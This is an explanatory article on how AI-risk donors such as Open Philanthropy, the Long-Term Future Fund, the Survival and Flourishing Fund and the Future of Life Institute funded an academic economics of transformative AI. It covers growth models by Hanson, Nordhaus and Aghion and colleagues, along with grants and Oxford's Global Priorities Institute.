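# How AI risk donors supported an academic economics of transformative AI

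## What economists mean by transformative AI, and who the AI risk donors are

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a young branch of academic economics, researchers study how it would affect growth, wages and human survival. Since about 2015, donors who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have funded part of that work. Their spending may have helped create a subfield that universities, journals and other funders would now keep going without them, or it may have supported a small circle of researchers who depend on the same few donors.

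### A definition from a donor

Economists took the term from one of these donors. Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A longer version gave three ways to qualify, any one of them enough:

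- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology powerful enough to drive such a transition itself.

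Transformative AI is defined by the size of its effect, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. A system that enormously sped up a few sciences and did little else could be transformative without being AGI.

Readers tended to underestimate how large a change Open Philanthropy meant by "transformative AI". Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, complained that people associated the term with the "4th industrial revolution" of business conferences, which usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history and found that the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. The term is still used loosely.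 *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some writers apply it to changes on the scale of electricity or the combustion engine.

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda that later tried to organise the subject, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) started from the donor's wording. They credit Karnofsky with the definition but include a condition that the transition happen much faster than earlier ones, although neither of his definitions mentions speed. They also mention a numerical threshold of at least 30% annual output growth, or roughly ten times the industrial-era average, citing another Open Philanthropy report. This is good evidence that the donor influenced how economists frame the subject, but it isn't evidence of funding, since anyone can borrow a definition without taking a grant.

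Most economics of AI deals with systems already in use, which gives economists something to measure. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate, covering more than 18,000 tasks, that GPT-4 significantly affects at least half the tasks in 19% of American jobs. There is no comparable data for transformative AI, so economists assume the technology exists and work out what would follow. The organisers of a September 2025 conference at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main US network through which academic economists circulate papers, told contributors to do this. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek contrast the resulting work with a 2019 NBER volume that dealt mainly with narrow systems built for specific tasks. This method can show what an assumption about machines implies for wages, but not whether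 the assumption will come true.

### Production, substitution and ideas

Much of the work starts from a production function, an equation that gives an economy's output (Y) from its capital (K, meaning machines, buildings and computers), its labour (L) and its technology (A). The best-known version is the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If markets are competitive, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. As *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains, technology in this function can't change how income is divided between workers and owners of capital. The function is therefore a poor tool for studying machines that might replace workers.

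The missing ingredient is the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how easily one input can replace another: if labour becomes 1% dearer relative to machines, σ is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers. In Cobb-Douglas it always equals 1. A more general function lets it take other values:

Y = A × (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Suppose an economy has one unit of machines, one unit of labour and A equal to 1, so output is also 1. Then suppose the number of machines increases a hundredfold while labour stays the same.

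| | At the start | 100 times the machines, σ = 0.5 | 100 times the machines, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Labour's share of income | 50% | 99% | 9% |
| Wage | 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.75 |

With σ at 0.5, labour is a bottleneck. Output stays below 2 however many machines the economy builds, and workers receive nearly all the income because their labour is scarce. With σ at 2, output has no ceiling and most income goes to the owners of the machines. Wages rise in both columns, even though workers' share of income falls when σ is 2. The example only makes machines more plentiful, though. Automation in the stricter sense, where machines take over tasks that people used to do, changes the production function itself and can lower wages.

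Technology also has to come from somewhere, and in most modern growth theory it comes from research. A simple version is:

growth in A per year = δ × S × A^φ

Here S is research effort, δ is a constant and φ describes how far existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. If φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, each fourfold rise in the stock of ideas, A, halves the percentage growth rate, because the flow of new ideas only doubles. Keeping growth steady then takes more and more researchers, so the supply of people limits it. But if AI does the research, and research effort rises in proportion to A because better technology makes more and better machines, a fourfold rise in A doubles the growth rate. Growth then keeps accelerating, and in the equation A becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. Explosive growth is a milder idea that requires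 only a rate many times the few per cent a year of recent history.

Economists disagree about how far the process would go before something stopped it, though none expects infinite output. The elasticity of substitution matters here too, because research consists of many tasks. If they substitute poorly for one another, the slowest ones hold back the rest, just as labour did in the first example. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the disagreement. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2017 that AI able to generate ideas could in principle produce a singularity, but that the sectors hardest to improve would limit growth. Tom Davidson and colleagues concluded in 2026 that a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Benjamin Jones, whose work Agrawal and colleagues describe, points to physical experiments, regulatory approval and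 the pace at which people adopt new things, none of which more intelligence would obviously speed up.

### Whose money it is

Open Philanthropy is by far the largest of the four donors. Its money comes overwhelmingly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), staff choose causes by how many people a problem affects and how deeply, how little other philanthropic money it attracts, and how much more money would help. They then look for grants within each cause. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts its giving at about $7 billion since 2014. AI is one of about a dozen causes, and roughly half of the $2 billion planned for 2026 will go to global health charities, so "AI risk donor" describes only part of what it does. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*,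 a 2026 digest that relies partly on guesswork, estimates its AI safety giving at $400 million in 2025, which is still very large by the other donors' standards.

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations from many people and was part of EA Funds, a grant-making service of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. The fund served longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. EA Funds reported that the fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, from 2017 until its managers announced its closure in August 2026. Most of the people who judged its grants worked part-time because, according to *Closing the LTFF*, the fund was meant to rely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it paid for.

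Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, donates through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its purpose is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and most of its grants aim to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In each round, the funders agree on a panel of six "recommenders", who read the applications and enter their estimates of what extra money would achieve into a simulation program. The recommenders then debate the results in a series of meetings, but the funders make the final decisions, according to the fund. The 2026 main round totaled $63.64 million.

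The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning and research organisation as well as a funder. In January 2015, Elon Musk gave it $10 million for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial (Galef 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*), and the institute held a contest to pick the first projects. Its largest donor is now Vitalik Buterin, the programmer behind the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whose 2021 gift serves partly as an endowment. The institute's *Finances* lists $26.7 million in grants to charities in 2025 and states a policy of refusing money from companies trying to build AGI.

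These four donors' judgements are not fully independent, so an economist with grants from two of them has less diverse backing than the list suggests. Tallinn has sat on the institute's board since its founding. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, records that Musk and Open Philanthropy both funded the institute's first contest. Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while working for Open Philanthropy. When the two organisations later tried to separate, Open Philanthropy offered to match donations to the fund at two to one, up to $3.5 million, to help the fund stop relying on Open Philanthropy's support.

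### Why pay economists

Timing is one reason. Karnofsky made AI a priority in 2016 partly because he judged that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and he admitted that expert surveys and trend lines provided little evidence. Growth models are another way to approach the question, because they turn assumptions about what machines can do into a speed of economic change. In EA Funds' May 2021 grant report, Bergal wrote that much of the AI forecasting work she found most exciting was "based in economics".

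Donors also want to know how much danger is worth accepting for a given amount of growth. Faster AI progress could make people far richer, but it could also raise existential risk, the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Economists have long studied similar trade-offs, such as the one between income now and the risk of death. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites Charles Jones's work on the trade-off between AI growth and existential risk. It also cites a paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society does best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and those who cause them don't bear them in full. Open questions like these suited the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which researched how to do the most good with limited resources.

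Another aim was recruitment. Bergal explained that the main hope for a grant to the economist Anton Korinek for an online course was to introduce able economics students to longtermist work. Bergal saw a significant chance that the course would achieve little, and worried in general that work for a broader audience could misrepresent longtermist ideas, though Korinek seemed careful enough to avoid this.

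In the same report Daniel Eth, a guest manager of the fund, defended a grant to a group of academic lawyers, arguing that policymakers and other scholars listen to people with prestigious credentials, and that such people would lend credibility to longtermist ideas. Eth also doubted that principled academic arguments often cause policies to pass. The argument was about lawyers, but it probably applies to economists too, since governments often consult them.

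These motives call for different kinds of spending. A donor who mainly wants forecasts can get them from a handful of good modellers. Donors who want recruitment or credibility need to fund field-building, which means paying for positions, courses, fellowships and meetings meant to increase the number of people working on a subject.

### What a grant looks like, and what the records miss

General support is money an organisation may spend as it chooses. It can pay for salaries and office space as well as papers, so it is hard to tell which research it funded. Project gifts, or restricted grants, are tied to a stated purpose. Coefficient Giving requires recipients of restricted grants to return unspent money or ask for an extension, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. It also caps university overheads at 10% of direct costs.

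Workshop money pays for travel, rooms and a few days of conversation. Its effects can be real but diffuse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, thank the participants in a March 2024 workshop at Asilomar, in California, for discussions that helped their draft agenda. A fellowship pays for a person's time, often that of a student or a predoctoral fellow (a research assistant employed for a year or two before starting a PhD). Adam Gleave, another manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, thought it usually wrong to credit the donor of a PhD grant with the recipient's whole later career. Gleave wrote in the 2021 report that most talented students find money elsewhere, so the fund had most often just brought forward their entry into a programme.

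Public records cover much of this money but not all of it. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that the organization lists the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months, but groups some similar ones into a single entry, and that it wrote summaries for most grants only from 2012 to mid-2025. Since 2023 it has left most individual recipients' names off new grant pages, and it has removed some from old ones, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*. This is a serious gap in a small field, because a grant to a single economist may appear only as a sum and a focus area. The Long-Term Future Fund made some grants anonymously and could refer applicants to private donors if they didn't want a public report.

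Other errors make the total too high. The sums in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) are recommendations, and some may never become grants. Adding up donors' totals can also count the same dollar twice when one donor funds another. A paper that doesn't mention Coefficient Giving may still have had its money, because Coefficient Giving often pays through other bodies, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and lets researchers choose whether to name it as a funder.

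## Before 2018: early papers and the first grants

Economists were modelling very advanced AI long before AI risk donors took an interest. Robin Hanson announced a formal growth model with intelligent machines in September 1998, almost seventeen years before the Future of Life Institute chose its first grantees. He signed the announcement, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), as a health policy scholar of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity. In the full paper, he thanks the foundation for financial support.

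### Hanson's economy of machine workers

The model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* extends the Cobb-Douglas function by splitting computers into two kinds. Ordinary computers (M) help people work, while intelligent machines do the work themselves, so they count as labour (L) alongside humans:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Ordinary computers and intelligent machines both get steadily cheaper. At first an intelligent machine costs more than its work would earn, so nobody builds one. As ordinary computers spread, output per person and wages rise. Once intelligent machines are cheap enough to pay for themselves, investors keep building them until an hour of labour earns no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

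Growth speeds up because the labour supply no longer depends on the human population. Let a be the yearly growth of general technology, n the growth of the human population and d the rate at which computers get cheaper. Then:

- Before intelligent machines, growth = (a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)
- After intelligent machines, growth = (a + (α + γ)d) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology grows 1% a year and population 1.5%, and that computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35%. With these values, output grows 4.3% a year under the first formula and 45% under the second, so it would double every 16 years under the first and every 18 months under the second.

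If the model assumes that customers insist on humans for certain services, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months and wages can rise again. If it assumes that technology improves with production experience, growth becomes extremely sensitive to the human exponent. Cutting that exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. People could still grow richer while wages collapsed if they owned a constant share of the capital.

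Hanson called the estimates conservative because the main version of his model holds the pace of innovation fixed. They are generous in other respects, because he assumed that factories produce new machines instantly, that nothing wears out, and that computer prices keep halving even when computers do most of the work in the economy.

The model doesn't predict when the change will come, and Hanson's estimates from historical trends varied widely. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) put the switch to a fast mode of growth roughly a century and a half away. Another of his projections, cited in the machine intelligence paper, gave a median date of about 2025 for an economy that doubles every year or two, but that date has passed without any such change.

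### Nordhaus looks for warning signs

Few economists followed Hanson. When William Nordhaus, a Yale economist best known for his work on climate change, took up the subject in 2015, he found very little on it in modern macroeconomics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) examined whether American data showed any sign of the acceleration that some computer scientists expected. The working paper acknowledges no funder, and Nordhaus declared no financial conflict.

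He argued that cheap computing can't transform an economy by itself, since people also need food, energy and other things that computers don't supply. The effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else. If it is below 1, everything else limits growth. If it is above 1, information technology makes up a growing share of production, and growth accelerates because the technology also helps to produce more of itself.

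Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed labour force, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. By year 80 wages were rising 200% a year, although workers' share of income was shrinking towards zero. Wages collapse in Hanson's model because an intelligent machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, whereas in Nordhaus's simulation machines never fully replace people, and the few things left to labour become very valuable.

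The simulation suggested what an approaching singularity should look like in the statistics. Nordhaus ran one test on consumer demand and six on production.

| If a singularity is approaching | What the US data showed | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods with fast-falling prices | Over 1929–2012, it tended to shift the other way | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | No |
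| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly from 1960 to 2012 | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software and research grew from under 2% to about 5% between 1960 and 2012 | Yes |
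| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | No |

Even the two positive results suggested that the singularity was far off. Nordhaus defined it as the point when growth passes 20% a year, which in his simulation happens once capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at its post-2000 pace, the United States would reach that level around 2100. The trend in the share of information capital suggested a date more than a century away.

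Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, had argued that official statistics miss much of what digital technology provides. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy 77% of information technology, and that its benefits to them show up in measured productivity. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5% of GDP. He calculated that even if statisticians understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, the error for the whole economy would be only 0.025 points. The working paper's arithmetic is wrong, because 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, a substantial error when productivity grows by 1.3% a year. Nordhaus also considered the two tests that came out positive, on capital's share of income and on information capital, the least exposed to mismeasurement and perhaps the most useful.

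Nordhaus's results are better evidence against a gradual takeoff already under way than against a sudden one still to come. In Hanson's simplest model, growth stays at 4.3% and wages behave normally until intelligent machines become worth building, so most of Nordhaus's indicators would look reassuring until shortly before the change. Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative and recommended repeating the tests as new data arrived.

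Nordhaus also shared some of the donors' concerns. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* takes its definition of superintelligence from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and warns that superintelligent machines might become humanity's adversaries. A leading journal eventually published the paper (Nordhaus 2021), so an economist could evidently do well-regarded work on this subject without money from an AI risk donor.

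### One doctoral student and a summit

The Future of Life Institute announced its first grants two months before Nordhaus's working paper appeared. It chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and named economics among the fields it would support, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Most of the money went to other fields. Several computer scientists planned to use economists' tools, such as game theory and models of preferences, but the clearest award to an economist was $76,318 for Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford.

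Webb wanted to find the best path for taxes and subsidies as an economy approaches full automation. *AI Researcher Michael Webb* (Kumar, 2016) describes the difficulty: technological progress depends on human effort, which taxes discourage. As the economy automates, more people may need support, which would raise taxes on the shrinking group whose effort still drives progress. Good policy might avoid this problem. The project's page lists only two outputs, the courses "Long-Term thinking about AI" and "Automation and AI", both at a summer programme that received $88,050 in the same round of grants.

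Webb went on to study AI and jobs. Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Michael Webb* advertises a talk on AI's impact on the labour market, and 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* introduces him as an economist from DeepMind, the British government and Stanford who is sceptical of explosive growth. Neither page mentions the 2015 award. The award may have encouraged a lasting interest, but Webb might well have followed the same path without it.

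Two smaller awards funded work close to economics. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, received $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. In his proposal, included in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, he planned to bring economists together with technologists, sociologists and policymakers in spring 2017. AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow, received $49,310. Grace expected this and a small grant from an Oxford institute to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

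Webb's and Vardi's awards total $145,318, so economics received about 2% of the roughly $7 million in the round. The Future of Life Institute's figures for the round range from $6.5 million in its archive of the programme to $7.1 million in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), but the share is about 2% across that range.

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the round because Musk had capped his share at $6 million and staff thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) mentions "managing the economic impacts of AI" among the subjects of the winning projects, but not among the research directions that staff found most promising. A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reported that the whole programme had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organised or attended 87 workshops. Staff doubted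 that they would have funded any of the six policy and strategy projects directly, but they had low confidence in that judgement. They didn't name the six, so it is unclear whether Webb's was one of them.

### Open Philanthropy backs Hanson

A year later, in June 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant to support Hanson, an economist who was by then an associate professor at George Mason University, for three years. The total of $277,435 includes $12,910 that Open Philanthropy added in July 2017, when the university raised the amount it charged to release him from teaching.

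Hanson proposed to study a world in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of ordinary software, with no single company or government in control. He would assume that the costs and value of software continued to follow roughly the same patterns, then work out the social consequences during and after the transition. Part of the money would pay a research assistant, and the work would ideally lead to a book.

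Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *George Mason University* that they wanted more scenarios analysed in depth and hoped Hanson's study would give other researchers a model to copy, though they didn't think his scenario was necessarily the most likely. They admired *The Age of Em*, his book about an economy of simulated human brains, but disagreed with some of it. He already had an outline, and they believed he would turn to other research without the grant. Their main reservation was that, in hindsight, the scenario might seem to have been predictably very unlikely, for example because advanced AI turned out to be unlike other software.

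That reservation looks reasonable in hindsight. Today's leading AI systems learn most of their abilities from data during training, rather than gaining them as programmers add one tool after another. But control of AI is still spread among several companies, so the part of the scenario about many competing developers has held up better.

The grant's results are hard to judge. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether Hanson had found an assistant, how the book was going and whether the work seemed useful, but the page includes no answers and lists no publications. The grant also didn't bring a new economist into the subject, since Hanson had been writing about it for 18 years.

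### Sloan money and the NBER conferences

In September 2017 the NBER held a conference on the economics of AI, which gave mainstream economists a much bigger meeting place. The conference grew into a regular series and produced the 2019 volume *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a general funder of science and economics, supported the series, and AI risk donors weren't its main backers. For the September 2020 meeting, the NBER credits a Sloan grant and the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups.

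The most influential growth paper from the first conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, did deal with extreme possibilities. Aghion, Jones and Jones promised in their 2017 draft to discuss "singularities" and "superintelligence", and they did so in a long section of the published chapter. The chapter names no funder and refers readers to an NBER web page for its sources of support.

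Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. In their model, output requires many tasks that substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. Automating another task raises capital's share of income, but the things machines make also become cheaper, and a larger share of spending goes to whatever is still expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Agriculture is the classic example, because it shrank as a share of the economy while becoming enormously more productive.

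These two forces can balance. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the economy approaches full automation. Growth still settles at a steady rate and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and costly. But this result holds only if automation is the only kind of technical progress, and capital's share can rise towards 100% if automation is too fast relative to investment.

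The same reasoning applies to research. As machines take over research tasks, a fixed number of scientists can concentrate on the fewer that remain, which raises growth without making it explode. But if machines produce all goods, the growth rate rises without limit, though it stays finite at any given date. If machines do all research, and existing ideas make new ones easier to find, the result is a singularity.

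With an elasticity of exactly 1, even partial automation can be enough. Suppose that machines do a share p of production tasks and a share r of research tasks, that output is proportional to technology, and that φ again measures how far existing ideas help the search for new ones. Growth explodes if:

r / ((1 − p) × (1 − φ)) > 1

If all three numbers are one half, the left side equals 2, so the economy reaches a singularity while people still do half of its tasks. The last step of the published proof was wrong. Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter credits Philip Trammell, an economist who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, with finding the mistake and supplying a correct proof.

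Aghion and colleagues put at least as much weight on what could prevent an explosion. Some essential tasks may resist automation. New ideas may also get harder to find, and AI may help researchers search for them but can't increase how many there are. Physical laws could slow growth even if machines did everything. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly and face thermodynamic limits. Firms might also have little reason to pay for human research if rivals' inventions would displace their own almost immediately.

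None of this settles how likely an explosion is, and according to the chapter, economists don't know enough to choose the right assumptions about automation. Anyone who later modeled explosive growth still had to address the chapter's argument about bottlenecks.

The donors' intellectual circle had some influence on the chapter even without a grant. The chapter cites a mathematical treatment of the intelligence explosion by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group devoted to AI risk. Its acknowledgments include Michael Webb, for his comments, and it cites his unpublished work with colleagues on what AI can do.

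Only a minority of the papers in the series dealt with human-level AI. The 2019 volume focused on narrow systems and dealt mostly with productivity, jobs, competition and privacy, or with machine learning as a tool for economists. The papers at the 2020 meeting included studies of hiring, health insurance and how companies write disclosures that algorithms will read. The meeting also covered longer-run questions, in a paper on automation and labour's share of income and in *Steering Technological Progress*, by Anton Korinek, who had turned to AI in 2015, and Joseph Stiglitz. The NBER didn't hold a conference specifically on transformative AI until 2025.

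## Economics at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, 2018 to 2025

Open Philanthropy's grant to Hanson supported one economist for three years. In 2018, Open Philanthropy began to fund Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where a few economists worked alongside a larger group of philosophers. Some of the early papers on growth under transformative AI came from the institute, but AI was a small part of what its economists studied.

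### Founders and donors

Donations from Open Philanthropy and the investors Luke Ding and Shamil Chandaria made the opening possible, according to the University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018). The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, and its first director, Hilary Greaves, is a philosopher. In a longer notice, *New Global Priorities Institute opens*, the university said the institute would work closely with the Department of Economics and study topics from animal sentience to moral uncertainty, but didn't mention AI.

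In November 2018 the Global Priorities Institute announced its aim to establish global priorities research as an academic field, so that governments and international bodies could base decisions on what would improve the world most. By the end of that year its researchers had chosen longtermism as their first focus. This focus could include work on AI, as one of several things that might shape the far future, but the field they hoped to create was much wider than the economics of transformative AI.

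Open Philanthropy gave more than £2 million at the start. Ding committed over £1 million, which secured several core academic posts, including those of Greaves and the philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen. He hoped the research would help people like him choose careers and decide where to donate. Chandaria, who trained as an economist and a philosopher, committed £1 million.

At first, Open Philanthropy supplied less than half of the institute's funding. *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2019* (Greaves, 2019) lists £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from other private donors since the institute began. *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2020* (Greaves, 2020) lists another £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy and £0.6 million from other private donors for the following year. Across the two reports, other private donors gave about 42% of the £8.6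 million total. The institute's update on the next academic year does not break down funding this way.

Open Philanthropy lists six grants to the institute, all under the title "general support".

| Date | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3,112,969 | Three research fellows in philosophy or economics, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | More research fellows in philosophy or economics |
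| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | General support over four years |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | General support over two years |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Operational costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | Operational costs |
| **Total** | **$17,626,434** | |

The first sum includes a supplement that Open Philanthropy added in August 2019. Staff gave little reasoning for most of the grants. For the second, Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* (2020) records only that Open Philanthropy saw much the same pros and cons as before, and that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

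These grants paid for the whole institute, including philosophers, economists, administrators, offices and, later, psychologists. No published budget separates the economists' share, and the first two grants left the institute to choose between philosophers and economists. Pay for predoctoral fellows is the one part of the economics spending for which an upper limit can be estimated. The University of Oxford's *Pre-Doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*, a job advertisement for 2022, offered £29,614 to £35,326 a year. If all 14 predoctoral fellows whom the institute later placed in doctoral programmes had stayed for two years at the top of that range, their salaries would have totalled just under £1 million. The cost of postdocs, visitors and workshops in economics is unknown.

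Open Philanthropy's own classification doesn't show how much of this money funded the economics of AI either. Staff made the first grant out of an interest in effective altruism, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* (2018). By 2021 the stated purpose was to increase the number of people researching humanity's long-run future, and from 2022 the grants came under global catastrophic risks. Staff filed none of the six grants under AI. A total of Open Philanthropy's AI grants would therefore omit all of this money, but counting all of it as funding for the economics of AI would greatly overstate that funding.

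### A slow start in economics

In its November 2018 update, the institute mentioned a "new economics team" and described ten papers in progress. Two were by economists, and neither of those was about AI. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan studied hand-powered water pumps in rural Tanzania, where more than 500 organisations had installed pumps without much coordination. He estimated that using one standard technology would raise the share of working pumps by 6 percentage points, because maintenance is cheaper when neighbouring communities have the same kind of pump. Philip Trammell wrote the other paper, which was closer to philosophy. He considered what people should do if they are unsure which theory of decision-making is right, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end.

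Less than a year later, every researcher at the institute who held a doctorate was a philosopher. Greaves made economics the hiring priority, and in autumn 2020 the institute took on its first two postdoctoral economists, Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick. Two philosophers arrived at about the same time. By late 2021 the institute had 15 full-time researchers, according to its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*.

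Philosophers and economists at the institute worked together more closely than they do in most universities. Researchers met in small groups to discuss a topic from a shared agenda, then ranked the papers worth writing. After one such project, on political institutions, Fryxell began a paper with Jacob Barrett, a political philosopher. Effective altruists usually expect extra effort to achieve more on problems that few others work on. But some political campaigns achieve little until they pass a threshold of support, so one more contribution might do more for a popular cause than for a neglected one. Fryxell and Barrett set out to study how far this weakens the usual expectation. Their project applied economics to the institute's central question of how to do the most good, and a young economist who took the job had to be willing to do this kind of work.

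In its plan for 2022, the institute gave the economists their own project, which was to build a network of people interested in long-run forecasting and draw up a list of questions that mattered for longtermism. Staff thought forecasting could become one of the institute's main research areas, particularly in economics, and that it might answer the objection that nobody can predict the far future well enough to improve it. Little of this appears in the institute's final list of economics papers. The nearest matches are a paper on short- and long-range prediction by Antony Millner, an outside affiliate, and Daniel Heyen, and a working paper on estimating the long-term effects of a policy without long-term data. Early versions of both were available before the project began.

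Staff also worried that their research would become too "ivory-tower", serving academics at the expense of people who practise effective altruism, and they planned closer contact with that movement. They noted that the movement was an important source of recruits and one of the main ways their ideas would have any influence. This is some of the better evidence for the view that donors were supporting a small circle. But in the same update, the institute reported growing numbers of outside collaborators, and its staff evidently wanted these as well as closer ties to the movement.

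The institute had no good way to tell how well it was doing. It relied on what it called crude indicators, such as the number of papers published. It began to design better ones in 2021, but put that work on hold when its research manager resigned.

### Training and recruiting economists

The predoctoral programme was the Global Priorities Institute's most direct attempt to produce economists for its field. *Announcing a predoctoral research programme in economics*, published in January 2019, advertised posts of one to two years for people who wanted academic careers. Fellows had a desk in the Department of Economics and could apply to take a master's course there. They spent about a third of their time as research assistants, a third on their own research within the institute's agenda, and a third helping to plan the institute's research and develop the organisation.

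The Global Priorities Institute named nine former fellows and the doctoral programmes they went on to.

| Fellow | Years at the institute | Doctoral study |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Trammell | 2018–19 | Oxford, after a master's degree there |
| Lewis Ho | 2019 | Stanford |
| Maxime Cugnon de Sévricourt | 2019–20 | Georgetown |
| Luzia Bruckamp | 2020–21 | London School of Economics |
| John Mori | 2020–21 | Chicago |
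| Evie Jamieson | 2021 | London School of Economics |
| Luis Mota Freitas | 2021–22 | Northwestern |
| Charlotte Siegmann | 2021–22 | MIT |
| Pedro Oliboni | 2022 | Chicago |

A later count, which gives no names, lists 14 placements. The additional five are at Berkeley, Columbia, MIT's Sloan School of Management, the Toulouse School of Economics and Zurich. Several of these departments are among the hardest in the world to enter, so the programme attracted able people and may have helped them. Bruckamp credited the programme with her place in London, and praised the individual mentoring and the freedom to develop her own ideas.

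It is not known how many of the 14 still work on AI. Trammell does, and he later took that work to Stanford. For the others, the institute recorded only a university, not a subject. Working there didn't imply an interest in AI. Mori, for example, assisted Marc Fleurbaey with research on social choice and welfare economics, and the paper by Mota Freitas on the institute's final list is about a method of funding public goods. Gleave's warning about PhD grants applies here too, since people who can get into Chicago or MIT would often have become economists anyway. Any effect the programme had was on what they chose to study, and no figures exist for that.

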